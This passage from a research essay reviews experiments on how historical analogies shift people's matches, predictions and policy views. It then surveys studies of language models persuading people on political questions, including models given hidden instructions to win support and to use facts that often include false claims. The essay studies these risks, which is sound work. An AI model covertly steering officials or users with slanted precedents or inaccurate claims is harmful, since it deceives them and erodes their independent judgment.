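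In the model, structural consistency means that if two statements match, their parts must match in the same order. Matching "Iraq attacked Kuwait" to "Germany attacked Poland" means matching Iraq to Germany and Kuwait to Poland. The model is also weighted toward giving each person or country only one partner. Enough opposing evidence can override any of these pressures.

ACME turns the pressures into a mapping as follows:

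1. The researchers rewrite each text as short statements, such as "Churchill inspires Britain". They used 76 for the Gulf War and between 112 and 124 for each history.
2. The program creates a unit for every possible match, such as Bush = Churchill or Bush = Roosevelt. Each unit has an activation, a number that shows how well supported the match is so far.
3. The program links the units. Matching "Bush inspires the United States" to "Churchill inspires Britain" creates a supporting link between Bush = Churchill and US = Britain. Rival matches, such as Bush = Churchill and Bush = Roosevelt, suppress each other.
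4. Matches between words with similar meanings get some constant extra support. So does Saddam = Hitler, because the students had to assume it.
5. The program updates all the activations together, again and again, until they stop changing.

At each update, a unit with activation *a* moves to

*a*(1 − 0.005) + *E*(1 − *a*) + *I*(*a* + 0.3)

Here *E* is the total support from linked units and *I*, a negative number, is the total suppression from rivals. Support pushes a match towards 1, suppression pushes it towards −0.3, and a match that receives neither slowly fades to zero. The full networks had more than 4,000 units and settled within 400 rounds.

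A much smaller network shows why selection succeeded with two histories and failed with the others. It has four units: Bush = Roosevelt, Bush = Churchill, US = US and US = Britain. Suppose an answer gets 4 points if it keeps a leader with his own country, because many facts tie the two together. It gets 2 more points if it includes a leader the history stresses, and 1 more if it includes a country the history stresses. These numbers are invented, but leaders get more points than countries because the students mostly followed the leader. The network favours the answer with the highest total.

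| Answer for Bush and the US | After the Churchill–Britain history | After the Churchill–US history |
|---|---|---|
| Churchill and Britain | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 4 + 2 = 6 |
| Roosevelt and the US | 4 | 4 + 1 = 5 |
| Churchill and the US | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| Roosevelt and Britain | 1 | 0 |

The Churchill–US history raises its intended answer, Churchill and the US, from 2 points to 3, half the score for Churchill and Britain. More praise for the United States would not help, because every point it adds also goes to the answer of Roosevelt and the US, which starts ahead. The crossed answer can win only if emphasizing the leader and emphasizing the country each add more than the 4 points for pairing a leader with his own country.

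The full model matched the students' usual answers for three of the four histories. After the Churchill–US history, it paired Bush with Churchill, as the students did, but split the United States between its Second World War counterpart (0.57) and Britain (0.41), whereas most students chose Britain. Spellman and Holyoak kept the numerical settings from earlier work instead of adjusting them to fit the students' answers, which makes the matches better evidence for the model. However, they wrote all the statements by hand and describe them as only a rough approximation of what students knew.

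### When readers do accept a crossed match

Perhaps people simply treat a leader and a country as one thing. If so, we could learn little about analogies in general from the failure of the crossed histories. Spellman and Holyoak checked this with a science-fiction story, in which they could choose the facts.

Students read about Anthar, a prosperous country with a kindly president, and about two countries on another planet. Grandus was large and industrialised, and Minutus was small and poor. In one version, a benevolent king ruled Grandus and an evil dictator ruled Minutus. All 24 students who gave a clear answer matched the president to the king and Anthar to Grandus. In the other version, the king ruled Minutus and the dictator ruled Grandus. Nine of 22 students matched the president to the king of Minutus but Anthar to Grandus.

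So readers will accept a crossed match if the facts support it strongly enough. The facts of the Second World War do not, because too many of them tie Churchill to Britain and Roosevelt to the United States. This limits an adviser who keeps to true statements, but not one who invents facts.

The limit gives officials less protection than it seems to. It rules out incoherent analogies, which a careful reader might have rejected anyway, but an adviser can still choose between two coherent ones, like Munich and Versailles in the border dispute. Readers also tolerate gaps in an analogy. Spellman and Holyoak point out that wartime Japan has no obvious counterpart in the Gulf War, and that people can still find a systematic partial match and leave the rest out.

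The story also included three diplomats, about whom students learned almost nothing except who had appointed them. That fact was nearly always enough to determine how students matched them. In the second version, all 22 students who matched the president to the king also matched the president's ambassador to the king's appointee. The less a reader knows about someone in a precedent, the more a single fact from the adviser can determine that person's role.

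### From a match to a recommendation

None of the students had to say what the United States should do. *The Coming Past* (Ghilani 2019) distinguishes two effects of historical analogies, defining the roles of the actors and making decisions, and the four histories provide evidence only for the first. The students also did not have to believe the analogy. The part that mattered most for policy, that Saddam was Hitler, came from the instructions. Roosevelt and Churchill both fought Hitler, so a student who switched from one to the other had no clear reason to change their mind about the war.

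In other cases, it matters more which historical role the reader gives each country. In the border dispute, the minister could compare their government to either Czechoslovakia or Britain. After reading a history of Munich that focuses on the Czech army and border fortifications, the minister might ask whether the country could hold the province by force, whereas a history that focuses on Chamberlain's flights to Germany might lead them to ask whether a concession would satisfy the neighbour. Both histories could be accurate, but the minister would probably ask for different briefings after reading each.

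An older experiment did measure recommendations. Gilovich (1981), in *Seeing the past in the present*, asked 42 political science undergraduates how to resolve a hypothetical international crisis. The description of the crisis contained irrelevant similarities to past events, and these influenced what the students recommended even though nobody argued that the crisis was like those events.

As in the memory experiments, a surface detail can bring a past event to mind, and that event then suggests a policy. Spellman and Holyoak cite Gilovich's study for this possibility. This makes an adviser's influence harder to spot, because the adviser can steer an official towards a precedent that the briefing never names, leaving the official no stated analogy to check.

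The two studies complement each other, but neither shows that a selective history of a named precedent changes the policy a reader prefers. Spellman and Holyoak varied substantial facts about a named precedent and measured the mapping, while Gilovich measured the recommendation after varying trivial details.

### Students and officials

Spellman and Holyoak designed the histories to exploit readers' ignorance, so the most obvious reason to doubt that they would work on officials is that officials know more. A foreign minister already knows that America armed Britain before Pearl Harbor, and would notice that the Churchill–Britain history leaves this out. Later experiments also suggest that knowledge helps people resist analogies. In *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022) found that lessons from the past tended to influence predictions more when people knew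 less about the present situation.

But few ministers know most of the cases in a reference class. A typical minister reading about the Åland Islands dispute would know only the facts the adviser supplied, much like a student reading about Grandus. Even people who know a famous case well may not have a balanced view of it. Johnson and his generals all knew the Korean War well, yet drew different lessons from it. An adviser who stresses only one of those lessons might have little effect on someone with a settled view of Korea, and more on someone who knows the competing lessons but hasn't decided which matters.

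Gilovich's other two studies used people with relevant experience. Fourteen sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated hypothetical players from written descriptions. They gave higher ratings when a description included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position. The coaches presumably knew far more about football than the Los Angeles students knew about the Second World War, but their expertise did not prevent the effect. But rating an imaginary player is much less serious than sending troops, and a coach has no staff to challenge the comparison.

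*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, observes that research on biases such as overconfidence often uses students or the general public, and that it is hard to know how far the results apply to officials. The officials in this study were overwhelmingly overconfident, much as members of the public had been in earlier forecasting research. This is some reason to expect that officials share the public's other weaknesses too, though overconfidence is a different fault from accepting a slanted precedent.

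The samples were also small. The difference between 11 to 1 and 2 to 11 is too large to attribute to chance, so the histories almost certainly influenced the students' matches, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in another group. The students also answered immediately after reading a single text, which the researchers had offered as help with the task. An official may have days between reading a slanted history and making a decision, and may read other histories in that time. Those could weaken the first one's influence, unless the same adviser wrote them all.

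## How far analogies move opinion

Spellman and Holyoak changed how their students matched the people in the analogy, but did not measure whether this changed anyone's view of the war. Other researchers have measured changes in opinion with survey experiments, in which people read different texts and then answer the same questions about a policy. The effects are mostly small, and several are zero. The participants were students and members of the public, and the texts were written by humans. The experiments are therefore evidence about whether precedents change opinions, but not about whether officials would be persuaded by them or whether an AI system could supply them equally well.

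### A president who cites a precedent

Americans think somewhat better of a president's decision when he justifies it with a historical analogy. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three experiments with 4,444 Americans. Each participant read about a future crisis and what a fictional president had decided to do about it. For some participants, the president justified the decision with a historical analogy. Everyone then rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that he "chose the best strategy". The researchers preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

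| Crisis | Richards's decision | Analogy | Rise in agreement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| China prepares to seize Taiwan | Send American forces | Munich, 1938 | 0.21 in the first study, 0.34 in the third |
| China builds a base with nuclear missiles in Panama | Blockade the base | Cuban Missile Crisis, 1962 | 0.17 |
| Myanmar's government kills Rohingya civilians | Bomb its forces | Bosnia, 1990s | 0.30 |
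| Iran is weeks from a nuclear weapon | Bomb the nuclear sites but leave the government in place | Vietnam, or the Philippine–American War of 1899–1902 | 0.02, too small to tell from zero |

Across the three studies, the average rise was 0.2 points, or 7.4 percentage points when the researchers reduced the scale to two answers. If half the people who read no analogy thought that Richards had made the best choice, about 57% of those who read one would think so.

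Blair and colleagues suggest that the Iran analogies failed because they gave readers a reason not to overthrow the government, but no reason to bomb the nuclear sites. Someone who fully accepted the lesson of Vietnam could still have preferred to stay out altogether, which was another option in the text. George Ball had a similar problem in 1965, when the French war was a reason not to escalate but didn't support any particular alternative. The wording may also have weakened the analogies. The researchers used the same passage for both wars and changed only the names, so people read that the United States had sent "tens of thousands" of soldiers to Vietnam, where it had over half a million at the peak.

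The researchers also tested several reasons why an analogy might persuade. After reading one, more people thought that the policy would succeed (by 7.8 percentage points) and that its benefits outweighed its costs (5.8). More also thought that the United States had a moral duty to act (4.6), though only the Munich analogy clearly had this effect. The largest increase, 14.2 points, was in ratings of Richards as intelligent, competent and knowledgeable about history. Part of that increase is automatic, because describing the Munich Agreement shows some knowledge of history.

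People who expected the strategy to succeed also tended to think it was the best one. That fits the idea that an analogy persuades by raising expectations of success, but the researchers did not vary those expectations separately, so people who liked the decision may simply have rated everything about it more highly. In the first study, the analogies did not significantly raise approval of Richards's performance or willingness to re-elect him.

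### A precedent compared with other reasons

The 7.4-point difference probably overstates how much the history itself contributed. In the Taiwan and Panama scenarios, people who read no analogy instead read a statement from Richards that the country had "never faced a threat like this before". This gave them no reason for the decision and hinted that past events were no guide.

The third study made a fairer comparison by repeating the Taiwan crisis with two added groups, for whom Richards gave a reason other than history. In one group, he predicted from gut feeling that China would go on to take more territory. In the other, he attributed the same prediction to experts from the Defense and State Departments. The Munich analogy moved opinion 0.17 points more than the gut feeling did and 0.08 points more than the expert assessment, though the second difference is within the margin of error.

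The Munich analogy outperformed giving no reason by 0.34 points, so roughly half of its effect seems to come from giving any reason, even the president's gut feeling. The published version, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), also reports that the other justifications work through similar beliefs, which suggests that a precedent is one of several reasons that can persuade.

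Earlier research on political rhetoric supports this. Blair and colleagues count a 2024 study by Jack Blumenau and Benjamin Lauderdale among those in which analogies had weak effects or none, and cite its finding that appeals to authority were among the most persuasive kinds of argument. This evidence lowers the estimate of how persuasive a precedent can be, but it is only partly reassuring, because an adviser can find a true precedent for almost any policy, whereas citing expert opinion requires experts who agree.

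One of Richards's precedents was selective. He says that Kennedy blockaded Cuba and the Soviet Union then backed down and withdrew its missiles. He leaves out Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba and his secret assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey. The full story supports combining a blockade with a bargain, not a blockade alone. Blair and colleagues didn't compare this version with a fuller one, so nobody knows whether the omission made the passage more persuasive. It does show that even in a study of precedents, a slanted precedent can easily be mistaken for a neutral summary.

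### Zelensky's speeches in four countries

Unlike Richards, a fictional president explaining a decision to his own citizens, the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had to persuade foreigners after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. He drew on different historical events for each audience. *Your Past is my Present* (Menon, Abramson and colleagues, 2025) showed excerpts from his speeches to people in four of the countries he addressed, and measured their emotions and their support for aiding Ukraine.

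The British excerpts referred to the Second World War, and the American excerpts referred to Pearl Harbor and the September 11 attacks. In Germany and Israel, Zelensky invoked the Holocaust. According to The Conversation's *Your past is my present*, he appealed to pride in Britain, trauma in the United States and Israel, and shame and guilt in Germany.

The excerpts changed people's emotions in Britain, the United States, Germany and Israel, in ways that matched the content. Support for aid rose only in Israel, where people thought their country was doing too little for Ukraine.

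People in the other three countries may already have supported about as much aid as they were willing to, which would explain why the analogy changed opinion only in Israel. But Israel differed from the others in many ways, and a single positive result can't show which difference mattered. The choice of event is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Germans also heard about the Holocaust and did not change their minds about aid.

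These results suggest that strong reactions to a precedent don't reliably show that it has changed people's minds. An official may be visibly moved by a comparison with 1938 without changing position.

### Munich against Versailles

Blair and colleagues mostly compared using a precedent with using none. In the border dispute, two advisers offer the minister opposite precedents. Ghilani and colleagues tested a similar situation with the same two precedents. Their participants read either that harsh treatment of Germany at Versailles had helped cause the Second World War, or that appeasement at Munich had. They then read, in what looked like a separate task, a made-up newspaper article about the nuclear deal with Iran. The article described the American stance as either uncompromising or conciliatory.

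If people apply the lesson, a conciliatory stance should look more dangerous after Munich than after Versailles, and an uncompromising stance less dangerous. To measure this, the researchers asked participants to divide 100% among three futures, in which Iran used nuclear energy for civilian purposes, used it for weapons, or gave up its programme. The score was the civilian percentage minus the weapons percentage.

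The first study, with 132 mostly Belgian students, found no clear effect. Exploring the data further, the researchers found that people who said they knew little about the news and about Iran's programme had tended to follow the lesson. They preregistered this pattern as a prediction and repeated the study with 392 people in Britain. The lesson again had no overall effect, but its influence depended on how much people said they knew, as predicted.

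The second result is less clear than it sounds. Less informed people leaned towards the lesson they had read, but not by enough to rule out chance. Part of the difference between the groups came from better informed people, who leaned slightly the other way, especially after reading about Munich. Perhaps they recognised a familiar argument about appeasement and resisted it.

#### The cleanest test

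Munich and Versailles differ in much more than their lessons. For example, Hitler was present only at Munich. The first two studies also didn't record what people expected of Iran beforehand. The third study fixed both problems by using the same past event for everyone and measuring expectations before and after.

The past event was Operation Infinite Reach, the 1998 American strikes on targets in Afghanistan and Sudan that the United States linked to al-Qaeda. The 361 participants, mostly Belgian and French, read accounts of the strikes that differed only in the last paragraph. One group read about new evidence that the strikes had provoked the September 11 attacks, and the other about new evidence that al-Qaeda had planned those attacks long before the strikes and that the strikes had prevented something worse. Participants then predicted how well Italy's part in the military campaign against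 the Islamic State group would go.

According to Ghilani and colleagues, people who read that the strikes had backfired were more pessimistic about the Italian campaign. The gap was about four points on a scale from −100 to 100, after adjusting for each person's initial expectations. Their predictions about a terrorist attack in Italy did not change. This time the effect did not clearly depend on knowledge, although it was again larger among people who knew less.

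Since only the causal claim varied, this is the best evidence that a lesson by itself can change a prediction. However, the paper's raw averages put the groups in the opposite order, with the people who read that the strikes had backfired less pessimistic. The groups started with nearly equal expectations, so the adjustment should not have reversed the order, and one set of figures may be mislabelled. The researchers also invented the new evidence. An honest selection of facts could not have produced both endings, so the study tests the effect of a lesson, not the effect of selecting true facts.

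#### The study that settles nothing

The fourth study concerned Catalonia, whose regional government had held an independence referendum in 2017 despite the Spanish state's opposition. The 397 participants read about Kosovo's 1991 referendum and the war that followed. In one version of the text, the push for independence was the main trigger of the violence, while in the other it played only a minor role and the violence would have happened anyway.

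The two groups made much the same predictions about Catalonia. The lesson may have had no effect, or both versions may have made people gloomier, since each described a referendum followed by a war. A third group that read nothing about Kosovo would have shown which was true, but the study had none.

#### The four studies together

Ghilani and colleagues combined the results for all 1,282 participants. They expressed the effect as *d*, the difference between groups divided by the standard deviation of answers, which is negative when predictions moved in the direction of the lesson. Overall, *d* was −0.08, too close to zero to distinguish from no effect. It was −0.24 for people who knew much less than average about the present issue, which would place the average member of one group at about the 59th percentile of the other. For people who knew much more than average, it was 0.06, or practically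 nothing.

The −0.24 figure assumes that the effect was the same size in all four studies. If the effect is allowed to vary between studies, which is plausible for topics as different as Iran and Catalonia, the estimate for less informed people grows slightly, but its margin of error just reaches zero. The finding on knowledge is therefore suggestive but not established.

### A peace process as precedent

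A precedent can also offer hope. People who want negotiations between Israelis and Palestinians often cite Northern Ireland, where the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 ended thirty years of violence. *Examining the impact of learning about a resolved conflict on attitudes* (Shulman, Reifen-Tagar and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments that tested this precedent on Jewish Israelis. Some participants watched a three-minute video about the Northern Ireland conflict and how it ended, while others watched a video about tourism in Belfast. Neither video mentioned Israel. Participants then rated their support for concessions, such as withdrawing from territory, on a scale from 1 to 7.

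| Date | Participants | Support after the tourism video | Support after the peace video |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2021 | 178 | 2.89 | 3.46 |
| February 2022 | 440 | 4.48 | 4.41 |
| May 2022 | 473 | 4.14 | 4.58 |
| August 2024 | 408 | 4.02 | 4.22 |

The participant numbers for the last two experiments include a third group. Participants in the first experiment answered fewer questions about concessions. Only the differences in the first and third experiments are statistically significant.

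The peace video had a more consistent effect on a more general belief. In all four experiments, people who saw it were more likely to think that conflicts can change, but it did not reliably make them more hopeful about peace. They seem to have learned that a bitter conflict somewhere can end, but only sometimes concluded that Israel should make concessions.

Shulman and colleagues expected the video to work better if someone stated the comparison explicitly. In the third experiment, one group first read a blog post, supposedly by an Orthodox rabbi, that drew lessons from Northern Ireland for Israel. The group's support for concessions averaged 4.21, barely above the tourism group's average. In the fourth, one group first read that people often compare the two conflicts, and it scored about the same as the group that saw only the peace video. The researchers conclude that stating an analogy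 at the start is less effective, perhaps because it makes people defensive. Their evidence is weak, since most of the differences between the stated and unstated analogies could be due to chance.

Even so, the unstated comparison did no worse than the stated one. In the third study by Ghilani and colleagues, the lesson had about the same influence on people who thought the two interventions were alike as on people who did not. Gilovich's students also followed parallels that nobody had pointed out. An adviser could therefore describe a past case without claiming that it resembles the present and still have some influence. An official asked later might honestly deny having relied on the analogy.

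### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from differences in what they measured. Analogies most reliably affected beliefs close to the content of the text. Zelensky's audiences felt the emotions he evoked, Israelis who saw a conflict end believed that conflicts can end, and readers of Richards's history lesson thought he was knowledgeable about history. Support for a particular policy was further from the text and changed less often. The most consistent effects on a policy question come from Blair and colleagues, who asked whether somebody else had chosen well. Agreeing with that is much easier than supporting concessions by one's own country in a conflict one lives with.

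An analogy's effect probably also depends on how settled people's views are. Nobody had an opinion about President Richards before the survey, but most Jewish Israelis have one about withdrawing from territory. Blair and colleagues also cite a Chilean experiment that compared police brutality to repression under the Pinochet dictatorship. The comparison increased support for police reform only among people already inclined towards it.

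The experiments that varied the speaker give little support to the idea that the remaining differences arose because Richards addressed his own citizens and Zelensky did not. Richards's analogies worked about equally well on members of his own party and the other party, and the rabbi, whom the researchers chose because Jewish Israelis would see him as one of their own, did not help. But no one has compared the same analogy from a domestic and a foreign leader, so this explanation has not been tested directly.

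Familiarity with the event made less difference than one might expect. More than half of the Americans in the second study were completely unfamiliar with the Philippine–American War, compared with fewer than 7% for Vietnam. Yet the two analogies did not clearly differ in their effect on whether participants thought Richards had chosen the best strategy, although Vietnam made people more confident that his policy would succeed. This is a weak test of familiarity, because neither analogy had much effect on the main question. The Northern Ireland experiments are better evidence, because most participants knew little about that conflict and the video still changed what they believed about conflicts in general.

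If an obscure case can persuade policymakers once somebody explains it, advisers have many more usable precedents than the few events everyone remembers. An adviser who wanted a minister to negotiate could then cite the Åland Islands settlement. A language model can search far more such cases than a staff member could recall.

### Whether knowledge protects policymakers

Ghilani and colleagues found that lessons had more influence on people who knew less about the present issue. Blair and colleagues preregistered a similar prediction but found no support for it. People who did badly on a short foreign affairs quiz responded to the analogies about as much as people who did well.

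These findings conflict less than they seem to. The quiz covered general knowledge, such as which president ended the Bretton Woods monetary system, and could not have measured knowledge of crises that the researchers had invented, whereas Ghilani and colleagues asked people how much they knew about a real dispute in the news. The quiz results are also imprecise. In the first study, the margin of error on the difference between the lowest and highest possible scores was more than twice the average effect of an analogy, so knowledge could have mattered a good deal without the researchers detecting it.

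There is no good evidence that knowing about a past event makes people harder to sway with an analogy to it. In the first two studies by Ghilani and colleagues, how much people knew about Munich or Versailles made no apparent difference. A minister who has read several books on Munich may be as easy to sway as one who has read none, though studying the neighbour's government might help.

If that holds for officials, one more precedent should do little to sway them on issues they follow closely, because they would already have their own expectations about what the neighbour will do. Encouragingly, the better informed British participants leaned away from the lesson of Munich.

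However, analogies may also have a strong influence on experts. Blair and colleagues cite 1994 research that found reasoning from past cases was particularly common among foreign policy experts appointed to the American national security bureaucracy. The officials Khong studied knew a great deal about Vietnam and still argued from Korea and Munich. Ghilani and colleagues therefore suggest that analogies may influence people most when they know either very little or a great deal. They did not find this pattern in their own data, but their participants were not experts, so the sample probably lacked people who knew a great deal.

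The two readings may both be right, because they concern different situations. Experts who reason from cases mostly use ones they already have in mind, while the experiments tested cases that someone else supplied. An expert with many precedents could rely on them heavily and still dismiss a new one, as Bundy relied on his own view of the world and rebutted Ball's French analogy. An outside adviser would do better to wait for a subject on which the official has no precedent in mind.

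Policymakers often face subjects they know little about, because ministers change posts and crises begin in places that a ministry has barely followed. Someone who has dealt with a neighbouring country for ten years may dismiss an analogy to Munich, but could be among the less informed when a coup in a distant country requires a decision by evening.

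## What makes AI systems persuasive on political questions

People wrote the persuasive texts in all of the experiments described so far. Language models can also change political opinions, and several large experiments have measured how much and by what methods. The participants were members of the public, and the models could choose their own arguments within a broad strategy. These experiments test whether AI systems can persuade people about policy, but not whether they can do so using precedents or whether they can persuade officials.

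Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues reported the largest of these experiments in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025). UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for up to ten turns, and then rated the statement again. The researchers instructed the model to win support for a set position without revealing that goal. A control group chatted with a model about something harmless, such as cats or phones. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for initial ratings. If the adjusted averages were 59 for the persuasion group and 51 for the control group, the effect would be 8 percentage points.

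The three experiments had 76,977 participants (42,357 different people, since some took part more than once). They covered 19 models and 707 positions, on subjects including aid to Ukraine and relations with China. The researchers randomly varied which model people talked to, whether it had extra training in persuasion, which strategy it followed, and whether it had any information about them.

Some participants read a 200-word message from the model instead of chatting with it, which is more like reading a one-page briefing. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points and GPT-4.5's by 6.9. Conversations with the same models moved it about three points further. A month after people chatted with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

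### Size, training and strategy

Larger models were more persuasive, but using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of only about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size but had different later training from OpenAI differed by 3.5 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. Training a model to imitate successful conversations made no clear difference. Adding a second model worked better. It scored a dozen or more possible replies at each turn so that the persuader could send the one most likely to change the person's mind. This added 2.3 points for the open models, which anyone can download and modify. It made a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A government or company would therefore not need a leading laboratory's help to build a persuasive adviser.

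Personal information made the model only 0.4 points more persuasive on average, even when it included someone's age, party, education and reasons for their view. An AI adviser may therefore not need personal details about a minister to persuade them. But the information did not include the precedents people already believed in, and such precedents mattered a good deal to Johnson's advisers in 1965.

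The choice of strategy had a larger effect. A basic prompt, which only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, moved opinion by 8.3 points. A prompt that asked for facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. The other strategies did less well:

| Strategy | What the prompt told the model to do | Difference from the basic prompt, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Lead with new facts, studies and evidence | +2.3 |
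| Mixture | Choose freely among the other strategies | +1.4 |
| Debate | Combine several kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.3 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | 0.0 |
| Storytelling | Tell stories about people's experiences | 0.0 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the policy to the person's values | −0.8 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views before arguing | −1.5 |

These are averages over several rounds of conversations. In the first round, which covered only ten issues, the debate prompt did slightly better than the information prompt.

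### More facts, and more errors

The information prompt worked best with the models that were already most persuasive. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under this prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion.

To check the claims, the researchers had one model extract them and another, with access to web search, score each from 0 to 100 for accuracy. The scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Of 466,769 claims, 81% scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. But the information prompt lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o, and for GPT-4.5 from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

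The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model that it could make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false claims were also no more persuasive. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, one of the researchers, says the errors occur because a model that has to produce a great many facts will "run out of good ones" and start using worse ones.

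Hackenburg and colleagues then selected the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, training and prompt. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of which were inaccurate.

Because the researchers scored each claim separately, their method would miss selective precedent.

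### Why dense information might persuade

The simplest explanation is that people change their minds when they learn something relevant. Most participants had probably never heard a detailed case for the position, and a model can supply one in a few minutes. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned also rose with the persuasive effect. In earlier research on human persuasion, voters likewise responded more to information about candidates they knew little about.

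But a long list of facts might also persuade by looking impressive. The conversations lasted about nine minutes on average, so nobody could have checked 25 claims, and a participant might have concluded that a position with so many claims supporting it was probably right. Jillian Fisher, a researcher interviewed by Science News, suspects that people think machines are less fallible than humans, which would make them more likely to draw that conclusion. The finding that false claims were no more persuasive than true ones fits both explanations, because a person who can't spot a false claim will learn from it or be impressed by it just as much as if it were true.

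For an official with time and staff, it matters whether people were persuaded by what they learned or by the volume of claims. If they were learning, fact-checking would remove some false claims but leave the true ones as persuasive as before. If the volume impressed them, a staff member could remove much of a briefing's influence by cutting it to its three most relevant facts.

The number of facts may not have been the cause, because the information prompt also told models to do several other things, including answering common misconceptions and building a logical case. The researchers assigned the prompts at random, so the prompts caused the differences in persuasion, but any of these instructions could have helped.

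### Precedents as a supply of facts

A historical precedent contains many checkable facts. A two-sentence description of the Åland Islands settlement can include at least five: the year, the two countries, the League of Nations' role, who kept the islands and what the islanders received. Most ministers would not know most of them. In the information prompt, researchers asked for this kind of evidence, specifying that the person should be "unlikely to be aware of" it.

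Precedents could also ease the shortage of true facts that Rand describes. A model that runs out of facts about a border province can draw as many more as it needs from other countries and centuries. It might then persuade without losing accuracy, though only tests of models restricted to accurate claims could confirm this.

However, a fact about Finland in 1921 is probably less persuasive than a fact about the province itself. The Finnish example can persuade only readers who accept that the two cases are alike, and Bundy's reply to Ball shows how easily a reader who dislikes the conclusion can reject the comparison. The figure of 0.3 points per claim comes mostly from arguments about present-day policies, so it is likely too high for precedents.

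If a model's historical precedents do persuade, it may be more because they appear to provide evidence than because they make vivid stories. Models that told stories were no more persuasive than models with no particular strategy, although the comparison is loose because those stories were about ordinary people's experiences rather than wars and treaties.

### Newer models against campaign advertisements

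The newest models in the *Science* experiments date from spring 2025. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested later models on 19,145 people and compared them with human advocates. The issues were whether to raise the US federal minimum wage to $15 an hour and whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents.

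In August 2025, some participants chatted with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4, while others watched a 30 to 60 second video of a human advocate. On tuition, the models raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, and the video raised it by 13.5. These figures are changes in the share of supporters, so they are not comparable with the movements on a 0 to 100 scale above. On the minimum wage, the video failed to play, so the researchers adjusted a result from an earlier study to fit the new sample. Their estimate for the video was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the models.

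The comparison favored the models, which wrote about 600 words in a typical conversation and could answer objections, while the people in the videos had at most a minute and could not. On tuition, the models were about one and a half times as persuasive as the video. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 had a similar advantage in conversation over their own written messages, so the format could explain most of the difference, but not all of it. In a similar earlier study, Claude 3.5 showed no clear advantage over human campaign material, which suggests that the models have also improved.

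In November 2025, Chen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4, each arguing against what the participant already believed. Claude had the largest average effect, at 18.7 points, and Grok the smallest, at 11.8.

The researchers also reused the information prompt from the *Science* experiments, but this time it gave no overall advantage. GPT-5's average effect fell from 20.4 points to 11.0 when it had to lead with facts, and GPT-4.1 had shown a smaller drop in August. Claude and Grok did slightly better with the prompt, but those gains are within the margin of error.

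To find out why, the researchers had a model rate 4,790 conversations on the use of ten strategies. Citing sources and numbers had almost no association with how much people changed their opinions. Suggesting an action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest association, and GPT-5 did this unusually often when it wasn't instructed to focus on facts. The causation may partly run the other way, because a model is more likely to suggest signing a petition to somebody who is already being persuaded. Openly challenging people and acknowledging uncertainty and trade-offs were both associated with smaller changes of opinion.

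The result about trade-offs suggests that honesty may make an adviser less persuasive. An adviser who cites Munich and then adds that Versailles supports the opposite conclusion is acknowledging a trade-off. These findings are only associations, though, and could arise because a model hedges most with the people who are hardest to convince.

Both groups of experiments show that leading AI models can persuade members of the public about policy, but the results differ on whether facts are the reason. Chen and colleagues tested newer models, but on only two issues, both familiar in American politics, so many participants may have heard the main facts before. Facts may still matter more on unfamiliar questions, such as a border dispute that a minister has just learned about.

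People's existing commitments matter too. In a companion study in *Nature*, which Science News describes, models tried to win voters over to the candidate they liked less. This moved voters by only about two to four points out of 100 in the 2024 American presidential race, and by about ten in Canada and Poland the following year. Few people changed how they planned to vote.

### Models with and without instructions to take a side

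Most officials will ask a model questions rather than ask it to persuade them, but a model with political leanings might influence them anyway. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* with 1,523 Americans and models including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Grok 4.3, which are newer than those in the other experiments.

The researchers first measured which way each model leaned on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Participants then had three-minute conversations about specific proposals and said whether they supported or opposed each one. Some talked to a model with hidden instructions to argue for the side it already leaned towards. Others talked to a model told only to stay on topic and behave naturally. Another group talked to a model that presented both sides, and a control group had no conversation.

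The hidden instructions made a difference of 10.6 percentage points. Without them, the models had no detectable effect, and the experiment was large enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would be meaningful. The model that presented both sides also had no detectable effect.

This is fairly good news about ordinary use, but it doesn't show that an unintended slant is harmless, because the natural conversations may have contained little slant. When Aldahoul and colleagues gave several models real users' political questions, a panel of other models rated most of the answers neutral. An answer can be neutral in tone and still rely on a one-sided precedent, as one did when Li and colleagues described the Capitol riot to a model in loaded terms. Three minutes is also much shorter than months of daily briefings.

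The result is a reason to ask who gives the model its instructions. A supplier or a ministry's own technical staff could write hidden instructions. A policymaker who asks for "the best precedents for standing firm" is also instructing the model to take a side.

### An experiment that would isolate precedent

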